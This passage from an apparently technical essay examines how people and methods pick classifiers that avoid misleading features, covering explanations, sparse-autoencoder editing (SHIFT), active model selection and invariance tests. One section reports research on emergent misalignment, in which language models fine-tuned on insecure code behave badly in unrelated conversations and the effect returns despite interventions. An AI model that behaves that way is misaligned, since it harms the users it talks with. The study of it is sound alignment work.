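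An experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues seems to contradict Adebayo's results. They deliberately trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Before seeing explanations, 10 of 27 graduate students trusted it and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. Afterward, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. But the students had all taken a course in machine learning, and the ten pictures they saw included a husky on snow and a wolf without snow, both misclassified. The experiment also had no sound classifier for comparison, so explanations that made people suspicious of every classifier would have produced the same drop in trust while adding 0 bits to a choice between classifiers.

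Much of the disagreement among these studies comes from what the judge already knows. Anyone who reads English knows that "Posting" has nothing to do with atheism, so they can spot the problem once an explanation shows that the classifier relies on that word. Most of the information they need comes from prior knowledge, as in the example with two groups of features. A blurred background is harder to notice and harder to recognize as a problem.

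The explanation also has to suit the task. Nofshin, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning*, used simulated users to predict which properties of an explanation would matter, then checked the predictions with real people. Faithfulness, meaning that the explanation accurately reflects what the model uses, mattered for detecting whether a model had used a forbidden feature, while robustness mattered for predicting how the model would respond to a changed input. Checking whether a skin-lesion classifier uses the ruler is a forbidden-feature task. A short explanation that leaves out minor influences might satisfy a patient, but an auditor relying on it could miss the ruler.

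### What an explanation is worth to a decision

Bits measure how far a choice narrows the possibilities, whatever is at stake. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, instead value an explanation by how much it improves a decision. In their framework, a decision-maker chooses an action a without knowing the true state of the world s, and receives a payoff u(a, s). With information V, the best achievable average payoff is

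R(V) = E_v [ max over a of E[u(a, s) | v] ].

After seeing a message v, an ideal agent works out the probability of each state and takes the action with the highest expected payoff. R(V) is the agent's average payoff across messages, and R(∅) is the best average payoff it could get without seeing one. The value of the information is R(V) − R(∅).

In the newsgroup experiment, the state is which classifier is better, the action is which one to deploy, and the payoff is accuracy on the web pages. Choosing without information gives an average accuracy of about 63.2%, and always choosing the better classifier gives 69.0%, so no explanation can add more than 5.85 points. A worker who is right 89% of the time gains 4.6 points, which is 78% of the possible gain from half of the available bit. If the two classifiers had differed by only one point, the same half bit would have added 0.4 points.

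Guo and colleagues recommend comparing three quantities. The theoretic value is what an ideal agent would gain from all the information in the problem. The human-complementary value is how much of this is missing from the decisions people make unaided. The behavioral value is how much real people improve when they receive the explanation.

They also prove that an explanation doesn't help an ideal agent who already has the input and the classifier's answer. If a program computes the explanation from these two things, an agent with unlimited reasoning ability could too. Explanations are useful only because people can't extract everything from the raw information. The proof doesn't quite cover a choice between unknown classifiers. Zhang's participants saw the same images and answers for all three candidates, but a map computed from a classifier's internals could give them new information. The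 proof would apply to them if they also had the classifiers' weights.

Guo and colleagues reanalyzed two earlier studies in which people judged individual texts with help from AI. Heat maps raised people's accuracy at spotting deceptive hotel reviews by 10 points, but maps that highlighted random words raised it by 7, so part of the benefit may have had little to do with which words were highlighted. When people judged whether product reviews were positive, no explanation raised accuracy by more than about one point. Guo and colleagues' framework could have been used to predict this from a pilot without explanations, because most of the explanations contained almost no information missing from people's unaided judgments.

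A third test was closer to choosing a classifier. An AI model, Qwen3-14B, stood in for a human judge and had to decide whether another model's training data had included toxic comments. It was given a list of the most important features that a separate network had extracted from that model's internals. An ideal agent would have obtained nearly all of the available value from three features. Qwen3-14B's accuracy rose by only 2 points with three features and 4 points with five, so it used only a small part of the information it was given.

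### AI models as judges

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people and AI models can predict which of two machine-learning methods will work better before anyone runs them. The researchers collected pairs of methods from conference papers and asked which would win on most of the benchmarks used to compare them. They recruited 25 experts, five for each topic, to judge 45 pairs about language processing. The experts' majority vote was right on 48.9% of the pairs. A version of GPT-4.1 trained on 6,000 earlier pairs and given a tool for finding papers was right on 64.4% of them.

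*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) reports a similar result with a much smaller model trained on public leaderboards. In *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), judges with no special training for the task read two complete programs and a description of the data.

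| Judge | Test | Accuracy | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of five experts (Wen) | 45 pairs of methods | 48.9% | 0.00 |
| Trained GPT-4.1 system (Wen) | the same 45 pairs | 64.4% | 0.06 |
| Trained GPT-4.1 system (Wen) | 1,585 pairs of methods | 77% | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 (Mule) | 869 pairs of methods | 61.1% | 0.04 |
| Trained 8-billion-parameter model (Mule) | the same 869 pairs | 77.1% | 0.22 |
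| DeepSeek-V3.2 (Zheng) | 18,438 pairs of programs | 61.5% | 0.04 |
| GPT-5.1 (Zheng) | the same 18,438 pairs | 58.8% | 0.02 |

Training on past results made far more difference than general ability, although stronger models have since replaced all of these models. The comparison with experts is uncertain because each accuracy, measured on 45 pairs, has a margin of error of about ±14 points.

Some of the figures for AI judges are probably too low. Wen and colleagues presented each pair in both orders and counted the system as wrong if its answers conflicted. If all its failures on the full test were such conflicts, it would have supplied 0.77 bits per pair instead of 0.22, because a person could ignore the conflicting answers and trust the rest. Zheng and colleagues found that their judges were more accurate when they stated higher confidence. They used the stated confidence to decide which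 programs to run, and their system reached good solutions six times as fast as one that ran every program.

Zheng's judges did worse at ranking longer lists. Their top choice was right 31.1% of the time, and the rank correlation with the true order was about 0.23. The lower accuracy doesn't necessarily mean less information, because a random guess is less likely to be right on a longer list. With five candidates, for example, 31.1% accuracy converts to 0.05 bits.

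These judges read descriptions or code and never looked at a trained classifier. Their judgments can help an engineer decide what to train, but they can't distinguish classifiers trained by the same procedure. A judge who reads the code would supply 0 bits for choosing among D'Amour's 50 ResNet-50s, which differed only in their random seeds.

### From pairs to a pool

A judge who compares pairs can search a larger pool by running a knockout tournament. Suppose 64 candidates from the ten-feature pool include exactly one good one. The good candidate wins if the judge picks it in all six of its comparisons. A judge who is right 89% of the time does this with probability 0.89^6, or 50%. At DeepSeek-V3.2's accuracy of 61.5%, the probability is 5%, compared with 1.6% for a random draw.

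If three judges voted on each pair and their errors were independent, the good candidate's chance of winning the tournament would rise from 50% to 81%, but the tournament would take 189 judgments instead of 63. Both percentages are too high, because the two newsgroup classifiers differed by 11.7 points, while the good candidate may have to beat rivals that use only one misleading feature and are only 4 points worse.

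Most comparisons in such a tournament are between two bad candidates. Asking about features avoids this waste, because a correct answer about the ruler applies to all 1,024 candidates.

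## Judging a classifier feature by feature

A choice between two classifiers carries at most one bit, but yes-or-no answers about d separate features can carry up to d bits. If yes and no are equally likely beforehand and each answer is independently right with probability a, the answers carry d[1 − H(a)] bits in total.

Suppose a dermatologist judges each feature in the ten-feature pool with 90% accuracy, then takes the candidate that uses exactly the approved ones. This candidate avoids all six misleading features with probability 0.9^6, or 53%, against 1 in 64 for a blind choice. The judgments of the six misleading features provide 0.53 bits each, or 3.2 bits in total. On average, 0.6 misleading features remain, so the expected deployment accuracy is 89.6%. A judge who picks the better of two random candidates 90% of the time would reach only about 82%.

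If three dermatologists with independent errors voted on each feature, the chance of avoiding all six misleading features would rise to 84%. This chance falls quickly as the number of misleading features grows. With 60 misleading features and a single judge, it is only 0.2%, even though the judge would catch 54 of them on average.

Unlike judging whole classifiers, judging features requires a list of features that people can understand. It also requires either a candidate that doesn't use the rejected features or a way to remove them from a classifier. Most experiments remove the features, so they can produce a classifier that was never in the original pool.

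### Words, image regions and risk curves

Words are the simplest features to judge. In a further experiment on the newsgroup classifier that relied on "Posting", Ribeiro and colleagues showed each of ten crowd workers explanations of ten messages, with ten words in each explanation, and asked which words the classifier should ignore. For each worker, the researchers retrained the classifier without the words that worker had marked. They showed each of the ten new classifiers to five more workers, who did the same. After a third round there were 250 classifiers, each edited by three workers in turn.

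A round took 3.6 minutes on average, so a path took just under 11 minutes. Workers deleted about 200 words per path when the messages covered many important words, and 157 when the messages were random. Accuracy on the web pages about religion, which the workers had never seen, rose in both cases, but more in the first.

A path shows at most 300 words, so its verdicts carry at most 300 bits, and much of that is repetition. Of the 200 words, 174 were each picked by at least half of the workers, so a second worker's verdict was often predictable from the first's.

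People can also mark the part of an input that a classifier should use. Tao and Shokri (2025), in *Machine Learning from Explanations*, trained networks on artificial pictures of foxes, which had triangular heads, and cats, which had round ones. A mark on each training picture showed the part of the head that determined the label. Training alternated between fitting the labels and making the network's internal response to the whole picture resemble its response to the marked part alone. The researchers then tested the networks on plain triangles and circles, which follow the same rule. With 100 training pictures, the marks raised average accuracy from 62% to 81%. Fifty marked pictures did about as well as 500 unmarked ones (77% and 76%), so in this task each mark replaced about nine additional labeled pictures.

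Inspecting a medical model revealed a dangerous rule that testing on held-out data could not. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues describe a project from the mid-1990s that trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. One model learned that asthma lowers the risk of death. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to admit could have sent home people who needed that care.

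The project's neural networks were its most accurate models, but the team decided not to use them on patients. The networks had surely learned the asthma rule too. The team could have corrected that rule but had no way to know what other harmful rules the networks contained.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a more readable model on one of the project's datasets, which covered 14,199 patients. It computes

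log-odds of death = β + Σ f_j(x_j) + Σ f_ij(x_i, x_j),

where β is a baseline, each f_j is a curve showing how one feature changes the risk, and each f_ij is a heat map for a pair of features. The model had 56 such terms, 46 for single features and ten for pairs, and it was slightly more accurate than the less readable methods they compared it with. It had learned the asthma rule again. It also treated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain as signs of lower risk, probably because those patients also get earlier or more aggressive care. An expert can set a faulty term to zero or redraw its curve. Deleting a term doesn't bias the average prediction, because each term averages zero over the training patients.

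If three of the 56 terms are faulty, correct verdicts on all of them carry about 17 bits rather than 56, because most of the verdicts are predictably "fine". Because faults are rare, a reviewer with 90% accuracy would on average flag more sound terms (5.3) than faulty ones (2.7). A full review is impractical for larger models. Caruana and colleagues examined a model of hospital readmissions with more than 4,000 terms by looking at only the six most important terms for each of three patients.

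The asthma rule, like the dermatologists' ink, is a structural conflict between training and deployment, so choosing a different top-scoring model would not have removed it. Whether the rule is a fault also depends on what the model is used for. In a later talk, Caruana (2022) said the model was good for health insurers, who only need to predict what will happen, but needed repair before anyone used it to make treatment decisions. The repair takes some guesswork, because a doctor knows that asthma should raise the risk but can't tell from patients who received intensive care how much it would rise without that care.

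### Switching off gender

In *FIND*, Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni (2020) used word clouds to show people what the unnamed internal features of a neural network respond to. Their text classifiers had 30 such features each. For each feature, a program collected the phrases that activated it most strongly and displayed the stronger ones in larger type. Ten crowd workers judged whether each cloud was relevant to one of the classes. The researchers then disconnected the rejected features from the output and retrained the final layer, which improved classifiers that had learned from biased data.

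Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to a language model in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, using a method called SHIFT. It addresses the hard form of Marks's problem, in which the investigator has only examples from the ambiguous set. The task was to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. In the training data, every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman, so a classifier could use gender or profession equally well.

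The features came from sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that break down another network's internal activity into simpler parts. An autoencoder rewrites a list of activations x as

x = Σ f_i v_i + b + ε.

Each v_i is a learned direction, which researchers call a feature, and f_i is its strength on the current input. Most of the strengths are zero. The constant b is the same for every input, and ε is whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. The method has five steps:

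1. Train a classifier on the ambiguous biographies. Marks and colleagues added a simple linear classifier to Pythia-70M, a small language model.
2. Estimate how much the classifier's loss on those biographies would change if each feature were zero, and keep the features with the largest effects. This left 67.
3. Have a person read the passages of general text that activate each feature most strongly, along with the words whose probability it affects most, and decide whether it is relevant to the task. The researchers judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant. One, for example, promoted language associated with women.
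4. Set the irrelevant features to zero.
5. Optionally, retrain the classifier on the same ambiguous biographies with those features still off.

The researchers then tested the classifiers on a set with equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. The gender column shows how often a classifier's answer matched the person's gender, so 50% is ideal.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender |
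|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% |
| 55 features removed using labels from the balanced set | 88.5% | 54.3% |
| 55 neurons removed using labels from the balanced set | 75.5% | 73.2% |
| Trained on the balanced set | 93.0% | 49.4% |

Human judgment removed the effect of gender about as well as a program that had the missing labels did. After retraining, the classifier matched one trained on balanced data. The researchers also tried the method on individual neurons but gave up because they could interpret almost none of them.

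Because the four groups are equal in size, the two columns also determine each classifier's accuracy on the disputed inputs, the male nurses and female professors. The original classifier got only 24.5% of these right, compared with 99.3% of the other biographies. SHIFT raised accuracy on the disputed inputs to 84.5% but lowered it on the others to 92.5%, so the edit also damaged something useful. After retraining, accuracy was 91.1% on the disputed inputs and 95.1% on the others.

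### Sixty-seven answers to a one-bit question

The 67 answers could have carried at most 67 bits. Because 55 of them were the same, the limit drops to about 45 bits (67 × H(55/67), where H(55/67) is 0.68). But if gender and profession were equally likely to be the right target, specifying which one the classifier should predict would take only one bit.

The researchers already had that bit, because they knew the task was to identify professions. The rest of the information concerned where the network represents gender. Pronouns, names and typical phrases activate different features, but a person who knows that gender is irrelevant can judge each feature by reading it. The 45 bits therefore can't count toward the six that the ten-feature pool requires. The misleading features in that pool are unrelated, so learning that the ruler is misleading doesn't help a person judge the camera. In SHIFT,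 if an algorithm could sort the features into a gender group and a profession group, a person would have only one question left to answer.

The diagnosis is very reliable because many features support it. A judge who misjudged one feature in ten would still call about 51 of the 67 irrelevant, which leaves little doubt that the classifier depends mainly on gender. The repair is more sensitive to errors, because the same judge would leave five or six gender features switched on.

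How much those leftovers matter depends on how widely a network spreads its evidence. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, a 2026 study of a classifier of aircraft photographs, found that each feature it tested carried very little of the evidence. The study suppressed eight selected features one at a time, everywhere in the image. The score of the correct class fell by 0.098 on average, and no prediction changed. Missing a single feature may therefore make little difference, and so may removing one that was correctly identified.

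Using labels would have taken far less work than inspection in this experiment. The original classifier gets the disputed biographies wrong 75.5% of the time, and the retrained one 8.9%. If a classifier gets one labeled biography of a male nurse wrong, that is therefore 3.1 bits of evidence that it is the original rather than the retrained one. SHIFT is useful when nobody can get such labels.

### What a feature's name leaves out

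People interpret autoencoder features by their behavior, meaning the inputs that activate them and the outputs they promote. A feature's behavior can be easy to understand even when nobody can tell two classifiers apart by how they behave as a whole. In the gender experiment, a feature that responds to "she" and "her" is easy to recognize, although the classifier's behavior on the ambiguous biographies did not reveal its fault.

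The general text used to interpret the features probably mentions male nurses, which would make the problem easier than its hard form. Marks expects that the ambiguous biographies alone would have been enough. Those biographies can't rule out a feature that responds to female pronouns only when they refer to a nurse, so rejecting that odd hypothesis depends on a prior.

Priors help less with subtler pairs of concepts. In Marks's example of a truth classifier and its human-imitating rival, the features may include "true" and "true according to people", which respond identically to every statement that people can check. Marks expects the interpretation step to fail completely here, because telling the features apart may be as hard as telling the classifiers apart. The case of the diamond in the vault looks more promising, because a classifier that tracks what the camera shows has to represent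 the camera, and an inspector could notice that the classifier's answer depends on that representation. Marks also hopes that studying how features interact will reveal more than studying their individual inputs and outputs.

The list of features is also underspecified, because it can change with the autoencoder's random seed. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, trained autoencoders with different seeds on the same vision models and matched each feature in one with the closest feature in another. Removing a feature and removing its match had nearly the same effect on the model's output for 12% to 70% of pairs, depending on the model, the layer and the number of features. A person's judgments of one autoencoder's features may therefore not apply to another's. Autoencoders also miss part of the model's activity (1% to 15% of the variance in the SHIFT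 experiment), and the person judging the features would not see a misleading one in that part.

The verdicts are also noisy. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) replaced the human judge with a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and compared its ratings with 60 labels assigned by hand. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement was 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession. If the ratings were yes-or-no and evenly split, the model would have matched the human labels on 72% of features for gender and 79% for profession. If the human labels were also correct, each verdict would carry only 0.14 bits for gender and 0.26 for profession.

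*SAEBench* (2025), a set of standard tests for autoencoders, includes an automated version of SHIFT that needs no judge. It picks features with a second classifier trained to predict the misleading signal, such as gender. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the edit achieves:

S = (accuracy after removal − original accuracy) / (best possible accuracy − original accuracy).

The human verdicts in the original experiment score 0.86 by this formula before retraining. But the automated test requires labels for the misleading feature, so it measures how cleanly an autoencoder separates known concepts. It can't show whether a person would have spotted an unknown one.

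Removing features with suspicious descriptions may also miss the main problem. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), the language model o1 read descriptions of the features behind several small classifiers and ranked the ones that seemed spurious. Pruning those features improved accuracy on shifted data, but by much less than the shift had reduced it. The researchers had considered another explanation for the drop in accuracy, that a relevant feature can stop working properly when the inputs change. A judge who reads only the description of such a feature would approve it.

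Judging features on a large scale is feasible. For *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022), crowd workers assessed five features for each of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet. They called 4,370 features core and 630 spurious, including all five features for 15 classes. With that split, the 5,000 verdicts can carry at most about 2,700 bits. The researchers then checked whether each feature highlighted the same visual attribute in many more images, and 96.5% of the core features and 86.8% of the spurious ones passed. Most features therefore had a stable meaning, but the check did not test whether the workers were right about which ones would fail in deployment.

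### Removing concepts during training

SHIFT edits a classifier after it has learned the wrong rule. Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, tries to prevent the model from learning that rule. People first identify unwanted directions in the model's activations. Then, at every step of further training, a program subtracts the part of the activations that lies along those directions, so the model has to fit the data without them.

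The main test was emergent misalignment, in which training a language model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly in unrelated conversations. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) credits the method with reducing misalignment about tenfold in two models, of 24 and 32 billion parameters, but notes that each new model needs its own autoencoders and a person to interpret their features. Methods that involve no inspection can also work well. Inoculation prompting, which changes the training data, reduced misalignment from about 20% to 3% in GPT-4.1-mini.

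Results on other problems have been weaker. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) applied concept ablation to models that had become biased toward talking about the subject of their training data. It removed five directions computed from differences in activations, without a person judging what each one meant. The bias fell modestly but remained substantial in every model.

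A model may also find another way to learn what the edit was meant to block. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) penalizes changes in a chosen set of autoencoder features during training. The penalty suppressed emergent misalignment for one pass through the data, but the misalignment returned with further passes, possibly because the chosen features did not cover every direction that could produce it. If so, the original verdicts could all be correct but still leave out some of those directions.

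The effect of changing a feature also depends on how it is changed. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that removing activity along a "persona" direction in a 32-billion-parameter model cut misalignment from 21.4% to 9.8%. In a separate experiment on a 7-billion-parameter model, researchers pushed activations away from such a direction during training instead of setting that component to zero. Misalignment rose from about 24% to 51%, while a push of the same size in a random direction lowered it. The experiment used only one random seed per condition, but it suggests that people can correctly identify a harmful feature and still make the model worse.

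## Testing candidates on disputed inputs and with causal checks

Testing a classifier on a disputed input requires only its answer and the correct one, while judging its features requires someone to look inside it and understand what it uses. If half the candidates call a mole malignant and the other half call it benign, a biopsy rules out half of them, which supplies one bit. Ten such labels could narrow 1,024 candidates to one, provided that each new input splits the remaining candidates evenly and every label is right.

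The ten-feature pool needs only six labels, because candidates that differ only in reliable features never disagree. Suppose each misleading feature causes errors on a separate 4% of phone pictures, which fits the pool's accuracies. On the pictures where the ruler causes errors, the 512 candidates that use it are wrong and the other 512 are right. A program can run every candidate on unlabeled phone pictures and group the disputed pictures by how the candidates split. Correctly labeling one picture from each of the six groups then leaves only the 16 good candidates. Random labeling would take about 61 labels on average to cover all six groups.

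Uneven splits and labeling errors both reduce what a label supplies. Suppose there are two classes, one candidate is always right, and all candidates are equally likely to be that one. If a share s of them gives one answer and the labeler errs with probability e, a label supplies

H(s + e − 2se) − H(e) bits.

| How the candidates split | Bits from a perfect label | Bits if 10% of labels are wrong |
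|---|---|---|
| 50% to 50% | 1 | 0.53 |
| 75% to 25% | 0.81 | 0.41 |
| 90% to 10% | 0.47 | 0.21 |
| 99% to 1% | 0.08 | 0.02 |

With a 10% error rate, ten evenly split inputs supply at most 5.3 bits, and the chance that all ten labels are right is only 35%. Reliably identifying one candidate in 1,024 would take at least 19 answers on average. A simple method is to ask three experts about each input and follow the majority, which takes 30 answers and gets all ten labels right 75% of the time. Five experts per input would raise that to 92%. These figures assume independent errors.

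### Choosing among pretrained models with few labels

Active model selection is the problem of choosing which tests to run in order to find the best of several models. In *Active Model Selection*, Madani, Lizotte and Greiner (2012) treated each model as a coin that lands heads when the model is right, and allowed a fixed number of flips before the final choice.

Testing the model that looks worse can be more useful than testing the one that looks better. Suppose every accuracy was equally likely at the start, one model has failed its only test, another has failed both of its tests, and one test remains. Their expected accuracies are 1/3 and 1/4. Testing the first model can't improve the choice, because even another failure would only bring it level with the second. Testing the second could change the choice, because a success, which has a probability of 1/4, would raise its expected accuracy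 to 2/5. Using the last test on the second model therefore raises the expected accuracy of the final choice from 0.333 to 0.35.

A label on a real input tests every candidate at once, whereas the coin version treats models as unrelated and tests them one at a time. The candidates' answers also show, before any labeling, on which inputs a label would separate them. *All models are wrong, some are useful* (Okanovic, Kirsch and colleagues, 2024) uses this in a method called Model Selector. The method starts with equal probabilities for all models and repeatedly picks the input whose label is expected to reduce the entropy of those probabilities the most. Each label multiplies the probability of a model that answered correctly by (1 − ε)/ε relative to one that answered wrongly, where ε is an assumed error rate for the best model.

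If ε is 0.1, this factor is 9, so each label moves the odds between two disagreeing models by 3.2 bits. Okanovic and colleagues found that using the best model's real error rate could give the evidence too much weight, and that a larger ε often worked better. They chose ε without labels by trying several values and treating the models' most common answers as correct.

They tested the method on 18 collections containing more than 1,500 models. It needed up to 94% fewer labels than the strongest competing method to find the best model, and up to 72% fewer to find one within a percentage point of it. It saved no labels on Drift, a dataset that differs greatly from the models' training data, and needed 24% more than the best competitor to get within one point of the best model. The method set ε to 0.5 on this dataset, which makes every label worth 0 bits and the choice of inputs effectively random.

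*Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection* (Kay, Van Horn and colleagues, 2025) introduced CODA, a method that gets more information from each label. CODA estimates a confusion matrix for every model, a table of how often the model gives each answer for each true class. The starting estimates come from the models' consensus. A label for one malignant lesion changes the estimate of how each model does on malignant lesions in general. CODA calculates each model's probability of being the best and selects the input whose label should reduce the entropy of those probabilities the most.

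Across 26 tasks, CODA needed fewer than 25 labels to find a model within one point of the best more than half the time, and fewer than 100 labels more than 80% of the time. On some tasks, it needed over 70% fewer labels than the previous best method. Kay and colleagues also measured how far the chosen model fell short of the best one after each of the first 100 labels. CODA had the smallest total shortfall on 18 of the 26 tasks. The table gives the average shortfall in percentage points for six tasks.

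| Task | CODA | Random labeling | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects, from paintings to photographs | 0.02 | 3.6 | 2.2 |
| Land use in satellite images | 0.7 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| Wildlife in camera-trap images | 2.0 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| Tumors in tissue slides | 2.9 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| Toxic online comments | 3.2 | 1.4 | 0.1 |
| Grammatical acceptability (CoLA) | 22.3 | 3.7 | 1.7 |

The satellite, wildlife, tumor and comment tasks come from WILDS, a collection of real distribution shifts. CODA was the best method on two of these and worse than random labeling on the other two. Kay and colleagues traced the failures on toxic comments and CoLA to unbalanced classes combined with biased models. On CoLA, CODA came to favor a model that gave the same answer to every input. Starting from a consensus could also be risky for skin lesions. If most of the trained networks had learned to use the ruler,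 the consensus would lower the estimates for the few that did not rely on it, until enough labels corrected them.

The approach also works for language models, whose correct answers may differ in wording. *Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations* (Durmazkeser, Okanovic and colleagues, 2025) describes Select-LLM, which measures how similar the models' answers are and requests labels where the models most likely to be best differ most. Across 23 datasets, it identified the best model with 15% to 82% fewer labels than the strongest competing method. It assumes reliable labels and a fixed set of candidates.

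### Training classifiers to disagree

If every candidate uses the ruler, labels can reveal the problem but can't produce a classifier without it. DivDis, a method from Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, makes a more varied pool before choosing from it. One network has several output layers, called heads, and each head is a separate classifier. All the heads learn to fit the labeled training data while giving different answers on unlabeled inputs from deployment. The training procedure minimizes

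Σ (labeling loss of head i) + λ1 Σ I(head i; head j) + λ2 Σ D(answers of head i ‖ expected class shares).

The middle term is the mutual information between the answers of each pair of heads on the unlabeled inputs. The last term discourages a head from giving every unlabeled input the same answer, and λ1 and λ2 weight the two terms. When mutual information is low, one head's answer reveals little about the other's, so they are more likely to use different features. Rewarding disagreement instead could produce two heads that use the same feature and always give opposite answers.

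Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on bird photographs in which every training waterbird appeared over water and every landbird over land. They measured accuracy on whichever of the four combinations of bird and background had the lowest score. DivDis with two heads reached 82.4%, compared with 34.8% for two networks trained independently. Using the same labeling procedure to choose the better of those two networks gave only 36.0%, because neither was good. Choosing between two heads takes at most one bit, so most of the improvement came from producing a good candidate to choose.

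Once such a candidate existed, a few labels were enough to select it. With four labels from the target data, DivDis did better than two methods that used 128 labels to adjust a single classifier. In another test, each picture combined a handwritten digit with a car or a truck, and one label was enough to choose the better head. A heat map of a single training picture also showed that one head relied on the digit and the other on the vehicle, so a person who knew the task could have chosen between them without any new label.

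*Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) found that the success of diversification methods depends heavily on the unlabeled data. DivDis worked best when the misleading feature predicted the correct label for half of the unlabeled inputs. D-BAT, a related method that rewards disagreement directly, worked best when the feature predicted the wrong label for all of them. Outside these conditions, accuracy fell by up to 30 points. Using the second-best combination of network design and pretraining instead of the best lowered accuracy by up to 20 points.

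Adding more heads to DivDis didn't help. On the bird photographs, with a weaker pretrained network, it scored 49.4% with two heads and 48.4% with five, even when the researchers always took the best head. Identifying one head of five takes up to 2.3 bits instead of one, so the extra heads made the choice harder without improving accuracy. Benoit and colleagues also proved that with two classes and 1,000 unlabeled pictures, 1,999 classifiers can fit the training data and agree with one another on at most half of the pictures without any of them doing better than chance. Because variety alone doesn't guarantee a good classifier, DivDis depends on the network's built-in biases to produce heads that use meaningful features.

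### Changing one property at a time

An experimenter can create a disputed input instead of searching for one, using a causal check that changes one property and holds the rest fixed. For example, erasing the ruler from a picture of a malignant lesion is a counterfactual edit, because it produces the picture the clinic would have taken without the ruler. A ruler can't affect whether a lesion is malignant, so the original label still applies and nobody needs another biopsy.

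In an idealized version of the ten-feature pool, the 512 candidates that use the ruler change their answers and the other 512 do not. Discarding those that change raises the share of good candidates from 1 in 64 to 1 in 32, so one clean intervention shows which candidates use one feature and supplies one bit. Real classifiers combine many cues, and removing one may lower the score for "malignant" without changing the final answer, so comparing scores is better than comparing answers.

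Testing every candidate on every edited picture takes little computation, but human knowledge of which edits leave the diagnosis the same is scarce. Smoothing a lesion's irregular border, for example, may change the correct diagnosis, and a classifier that then changes its answer may be working properly.

The edit must also leave the image's other features unchanged. Suppose erasing the ruler accidentally smooths part of the lesion's border, so candidates that use either the ruler or the border change their answers. Discarding them would leave 256 candidates, eight of them good. The share of good candidates would still be 1 in 32, but half of the good ones would be gone. If the edit damaged the lesion's texture, which all 1,024 candidates use, every candidate might change its answer, and then the check would not help distinguish good candidates from bad ones.

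### Comparing environments

A counterfactual edit shows whether a classifier uses the ruler, but not whether the ruler is a reliable sign of cancer. When nobody knows which features are reliable, data from several environments, such as different clinics, can help. If a third clinic puts a ruler beside every lesion, the ruler no longer predicts the diagnosis there, which shows that it is unreliable.

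Invariant causal prediction turns this comparison into a statistical procedure. For every subset of the features, it tests whether the probability of each label, given those features, is the same in all environments. It keeps only the features that appear in every subset that passes. If no hidden factor affects both the label and its causes, and the environments don't alter the label directly, the features it keeps are very probably direct causes of the label.

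Ten features have 1,024 subsets, one for each candidate in the pool. If only the 16 subsets without a misleading feature passed, no feature would appear in all of them. The method would then keep none of the ten features, which corresponds to the good candidate that relies on the core feature alone.

The procedure can also reject useful signs, because a lesion's appearance is an effect of cancer rather than a cause. Suppose 80% of malignant lesions and 20% of benign ones have an irregular border in every clinic. A lesion with an irregular border then has an 80% chance of being malignant in a clinic where half of all lesions are malignant, and a 31% chance in a clinic where a tenth are. A test for invariance would reject the border because this probability differs between the clinics, even though the border is an equally good sign in both.

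Detecting a misleading feature requires at least two environments in which it tracks the label differently. Suppose each additional clinic has an even chance of breaking the link between each misleading feature and the label, independently of the other features and clinics. One extra clinic would then expose all six misleading features in the pool only 1.6% of the time, and two would do so 18% of the time. Seven would be needed for a 95% chance. If every clinic puts rulers only beside suspicious lesions, adding more such clinics would never expose the ruler.

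Experiments on Colored MNIST show the same difficulty. In this dataset of handwritten digits, color is the misleading feature. Its link to the label has a strength of +90% in one environment, +80% in a second and −90% in a third, where it is reversed. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022) reports that standard methods were accurate in the first two environments but did badly in the third. Adding an environment at +70% left a large gap between the worst environment and the typical one. Adding one at −80%, where relying on color led to mistakes, made the gap much smaller.

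### Ordinary training as a rival

Domain generalization means training a classifier on several environments, or domains, so that it works in a new one. Many methods for this build on invariance. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) learns features for which the same final classifier is best in every domain. CORAL makes the statistics of a network's internal features similar across domains, and GroupDRO gives the most weight to the domain with the highest loss.

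Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, 2020) built a test suite called DomainBed to compare nine methods on seven datasets under the same conditions. They considered three ways of selecting the final model and argued that a method without a selection rule is incomplete. Ordinary training, which minimizes the average loss over all the training data, matched the best results available when they implemented it carefully.

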